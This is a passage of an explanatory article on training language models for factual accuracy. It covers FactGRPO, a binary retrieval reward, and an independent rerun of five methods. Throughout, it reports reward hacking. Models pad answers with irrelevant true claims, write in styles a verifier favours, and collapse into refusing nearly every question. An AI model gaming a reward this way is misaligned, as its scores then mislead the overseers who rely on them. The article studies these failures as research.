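The first term equals precision times *T*/(1 + *T*), a factor that grows with the number of claims. An answer whose claims are all supported gets 0.50 with one claim, 0.91 with ten and 0.98 with fifty. Adding a claim that has probability *q* of being supported raises the expected value of *S*/(1 + *T*) whenever *q* is greater than the current value. This threshold corresponds to *c* in the short-answer rule. A model whose answers score 0.45 on this term can raise its expected score by adding any claim with more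 than a 45% chance of being supported, and a general statement about garden designers is almost certain to be supported.

The Meta researchers knew that a model could exploit a reward for supported claims. In an early experiment, a model replied to "Who is Leon Wildes?" that he was an immigration attorney, then listed correct facts about immigration law. They added the judge to prevent this and tested how much it helped. These are averages over six benchmarks for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters:

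| Reward | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Answers preferred to the original model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| First term only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| First term and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| First term and judge (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The models in the second and third rows did better than the original model on both factual measures, but GPT-4o, which made the comparisons in the last column, preferred the original model's answers. The researchers found that these models had added true general statements with little bearing on the question. The judge largely stopped this and lowered precision by only a few points. The problem returned when detail was weighted heavily.

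### One point for an answer without errors

The same year, *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) proposed a *binary retrieval-augmented reward*. The researchers collected up to ten web pages in advance for each training question. A program picks the eight passages closest to the model's answer, and a language model, Qwen3-32B, checks whether the passages contradict the answer. The reward is 0 if it finds any contradictions and 1 if it finds none.

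Answer A gets 1 and answer B gets 0. Padding A with nine true claims doesn't raise its score, which removes the incentive to pad in FactGRPO's first term. "I don't know" also gets 1, since no source contradicts it, and so does a false claim that the passages don't mention. If B corrected its two errors but kept its invented reference, it would get 1 as long as no passage contradicted the reference.

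Under this reward, an answer with probability *p* of being right is worth *p* on average and an abstention is always worth 1, the reverse of right-or-wrong scoring, which favours guessing. A model that maximised this reward alone would never answer anything. A penalty on the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model, multiplied by a small constant β, prevents this. In theory, the best model with this penalty multiplies the original probability of each response by e^(*r*/β), where *r* is the reward, and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

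When β is small, this removes the answers that earn 0 and keeps the proportions among the rest. Suppose the original model answers a question correctly 30% of the time, abstains 10% and is wrong 60%. The ideal trained model is then correct 75% of the time and abstains 25%. Real training falls short because the model has to recognise from the question alone which answers would be wrong.

The researchers trained Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters. The share of false claims in its long answers fell from 61.9% to 37.5%. On short questions that allowed "I don't know", it gave far fewer wrong answers and slightly fewer correct ones. The figures are rounded, and some of them follow from the published ones by simple arithmetic:

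| | PopQA before | PopQA after | GPQA before | GPQA after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 20% | 18% | 49% | 44% |
| Wrong | 71% | 27% | 50% | 28% |
| "I don't know" | 8% | 55% | 1% | 28% |

The trained model would rank below the original on an accuracy leaderboard for both tests. With a penalty of 1 point per error, training raises its score from −51 to −9 on PopQA, a set of short factual questions, and from −1 to 16 on GPQA. When the researchers told both models to make their best guess, the trained model was right slightly more often than the original, so it had not lost the knowledge.

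Its long answers got shorter, mostly because they contained fewer false claims. The average number of claims per biography fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6.

Ten tests of other skills, including mathematics, programming and following instructions, averaged 61.6 before training with the binary reward and 62.2 after. This stability is partly guaranteed, because the researchers stopped training if any of the ten scores fell by more than 10%, but they also used the tests to compare other rewards. Training on VeriScore cut the false claims in long answers almost as much as the binary reward did, to 40.6%. But it lowered the model's score on AlpacaEval, where an AI judge compares answers to everyday requests, from 54.7 to 42.2, while the binary reward lowered it only to 53.9.

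Training on an AI judge's overall rating, with no fact-checking, raised the share of false claims from 61.9% to 65.4%. In one example, the researchers corrected a factual error, and the judge's rating of the answer rose by only 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 10.

They also tried a compromise in which the verifier rated factual accuracy from 0 to 10. The model learned to write in styles that the verifier rated highly, even though the verifier had the sources and was told to judge only the facts. The model had less opportunity to do this when the verifier answered a yes-or-no question about contradictions.

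### Five methods rerun

All these results come from the people who invented the methods. In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues published the first independent rerun of five such methods, including FactGRPO but not the binary reward. They first repeated each experiment as closely as they could in its original setup, and could not fully reproduce the published results for any of the five.

FLAME trains a model to prefer answers with higher factual precision. When replicated, its gain on biographies was 2.6 points, about half the published 5.6. The claim that the training does not reduce helpfulness did not replicate. An AI judge preferred FLAME's answers to those of an ordinarily trained model 37.7% of the time, compared with 51.2% in the published results.

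FactAlign labels single sentences as well as whole answers. The developers' released model scored 2.7 points higher on F1@100 than its starting point. When Amatya and colleagues trained their own version without one part of the training data, it lost 2.6 points.

FAITH includes in the prompt how likely the model is to know the answer, and is supposed to teach the model to refuse when it doesn't know. When researchers reran the method, the model never refused. They trained it on short answers, as the method prescribes, and its biographies shrank from 274 words to 3.

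KnowRL gives a model 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for abstaining and −1 for an error. If the model has probability *p* of being correct, answering earns 3*p* − 1 points on average, so abstaining earns more whenever *p* is below two-thirds. The released model's accuracy on 500 SimpleQA questions rose from 2.0% to 5.7%, close to what its developers had reported. But this accuracy counts only the questions the model answers, and the share it declined rose from 10% to 93%. The number of correct answers fell from nine to two.

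The rerun of FactGRPO is the least conclusive. It used 400 training steps, about 11% of the original number, and trained only a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. Precision rose by 1.1 points on biographies and 2.8 on Alpaca-Fact, compared with gains of around 20 points in the original paper. Amatya and colleagues say their result shows the effect of a tenth of the training and doesn't settle how well the full method works.

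They then used all five methods to train the same model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, and tested each resulting model on 1,000 SimpleQA questions, the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, 495 biographies and 253 Alpaca-Fact requests. VeriScore checked the long answers and GPT-4o graded the short ones. The share of wrong SimpleQA answers in the table is calculated from the published shares of correct answers and abstentions.

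| Method | SimpleQA correct | SimpleQA wrong | TruthfulQA correct | Biographies, claims supported | Alpaca-Fact, claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 3.4% | 15.4% | 41.6% | 35.1% | 61.8% |
| FLAME | 3.2% | 11.7% | 42.4% | 33.8% | 62.1% |
| FactAlign | 3.2% | 15.5% | 43.5% | 34.3% | 59.8% |
| KnowRL | 3.2% | 14.6% | 40.3% | 28.1% | 58.2% |
| FactGRPO | 5.2% | 53.4% | 23.1% | 34.2% | 62.4% |
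| FAITH | 4.9% | 95.1% | 17.0% | 37.4% | 10.1% |

Only two gains over the original model were statistically significant, both on biographies after the researchers had removed irrelevant claims. FAITH had higher precision, but its typical biography was a few words long and contained less than one claim. FactGRPO's F1@*K* was higher by 0.017 at *K* = 20, but the gain was no longer significant at *K* = 23, the median after the researchers had added this run to the comparison.

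FactGRPO and FAITH answer the most SimpleQA questions correctly and would rank first under right-or-wrong scoring, but this is because they guess more often. The original model declined 81% of the questions, FactGRPO declined 41% and FAITH none. With a penalty of 1 point per error, the original model scores −12, FactGRPO −48 and FAITH −90.

FactGRPO's formula gave higher rewards to answers with more supported but irrelevant claims. The answer about garden designers scored 0.93 on the first term. About 36% of FactGRPO's biographies contained irrelevant claims of this kind, but so did 36 to 46% of the biographies from the other methods that wrote full answers. The short rerun therefore doesn't show that training taught the model to make them.

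Amatya and colleagues also scored every model's answers with every method's reward. FLAME's reward scored the original model's answers higher than FLAME's own. FactGRPO's reward favoured its own model by about one point, but only because it gives −1 to any answer that lacks the required markers around the reasoning, and no other model used those markers. This format check would have produced the gap even if every answer had been equally true.

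These results are weaker evidence against the methods than they may look, because the researchers tested each method in a single training run on one small model, with less computing power than the original teams had. Most of the changes also happened during supervised fine-tuning, before the rewards were introduced, so the rewards had little time to have an effect. The work on binary rewards is evidence for FactGRPO's approach, since a separate team trained a different model on VeriScore and cut its false claims by a third. Still, the evidence supports narrower claims than the original papers made, and nobody outside the original teams has yet shown that one of the five methods can greatly reduce false claims without a loss elsewhere.

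### What checking costs

Having people check the facts in one long answer costs about $4, according to a FActScore estimate cited by Chen, Kulikov and colleagues. Their small reinforcement learning run scored about 16,000 answers (four for each of 4,000 questions), so human checking would have cost about $64,000. Software is cheaper but slow. The original VeriScore took two minutes per answer, or 22 days for 16,000 answers checked one at a time. The researchers cut the time to under five seconds per answer by doing many steps at once, with eight copies of a 70-billion-parameter model on 32 graphics processors. Producing the answers and training on them used another 40 processors.

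The binary reward is two to four times faster than VeriScore because the verifier reads the whole answer once instead of checking each claim separately. However, the verifier has less evidence per claim. It gets eight passages of up to 512 tokens each, or about 4,100 tokens in total. For an answer with 50 claims, that is about 80 tokens per claim, compared with up to 1,024 in the same team's version of VeriScore. The reward does not penalize a false claim that none of the eight passages mentions, and longer answers can contain more such claims.

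If the verifier did catch every error, long answers would instead be at a disadvantage. An answer whose claims are each 95% likely to be right has a 60% chance of being free of errors with 10 claims and an 8% chance with 50. The reward then favours short answers. When the researchers made the penalty for moving away from the original model too weak, the model wrote brief, uninformative answers that contained few errors but scored lower on AlpacaEval.

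Rewarding abstention can also produce a model that refuses everything. In four of the first runs in the KnowRL reruns, the model ended up declining 97 to 100% of the questions. Lowering the learning rate and adding a round of supervised fine-tuning beforehand prevented this collapse without changing the reward.

In a long answer, a model can leave out only the claims it is unsure of instead of refusing the whole question. In *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026), the model attaches a confidence score to each of its claims, and a program composes the answer from those above a threshold. An answer about solder, for example, could give its composition and the melting points of the two pure metals, but omit the melting point of the alloy if the model was unsure of it.
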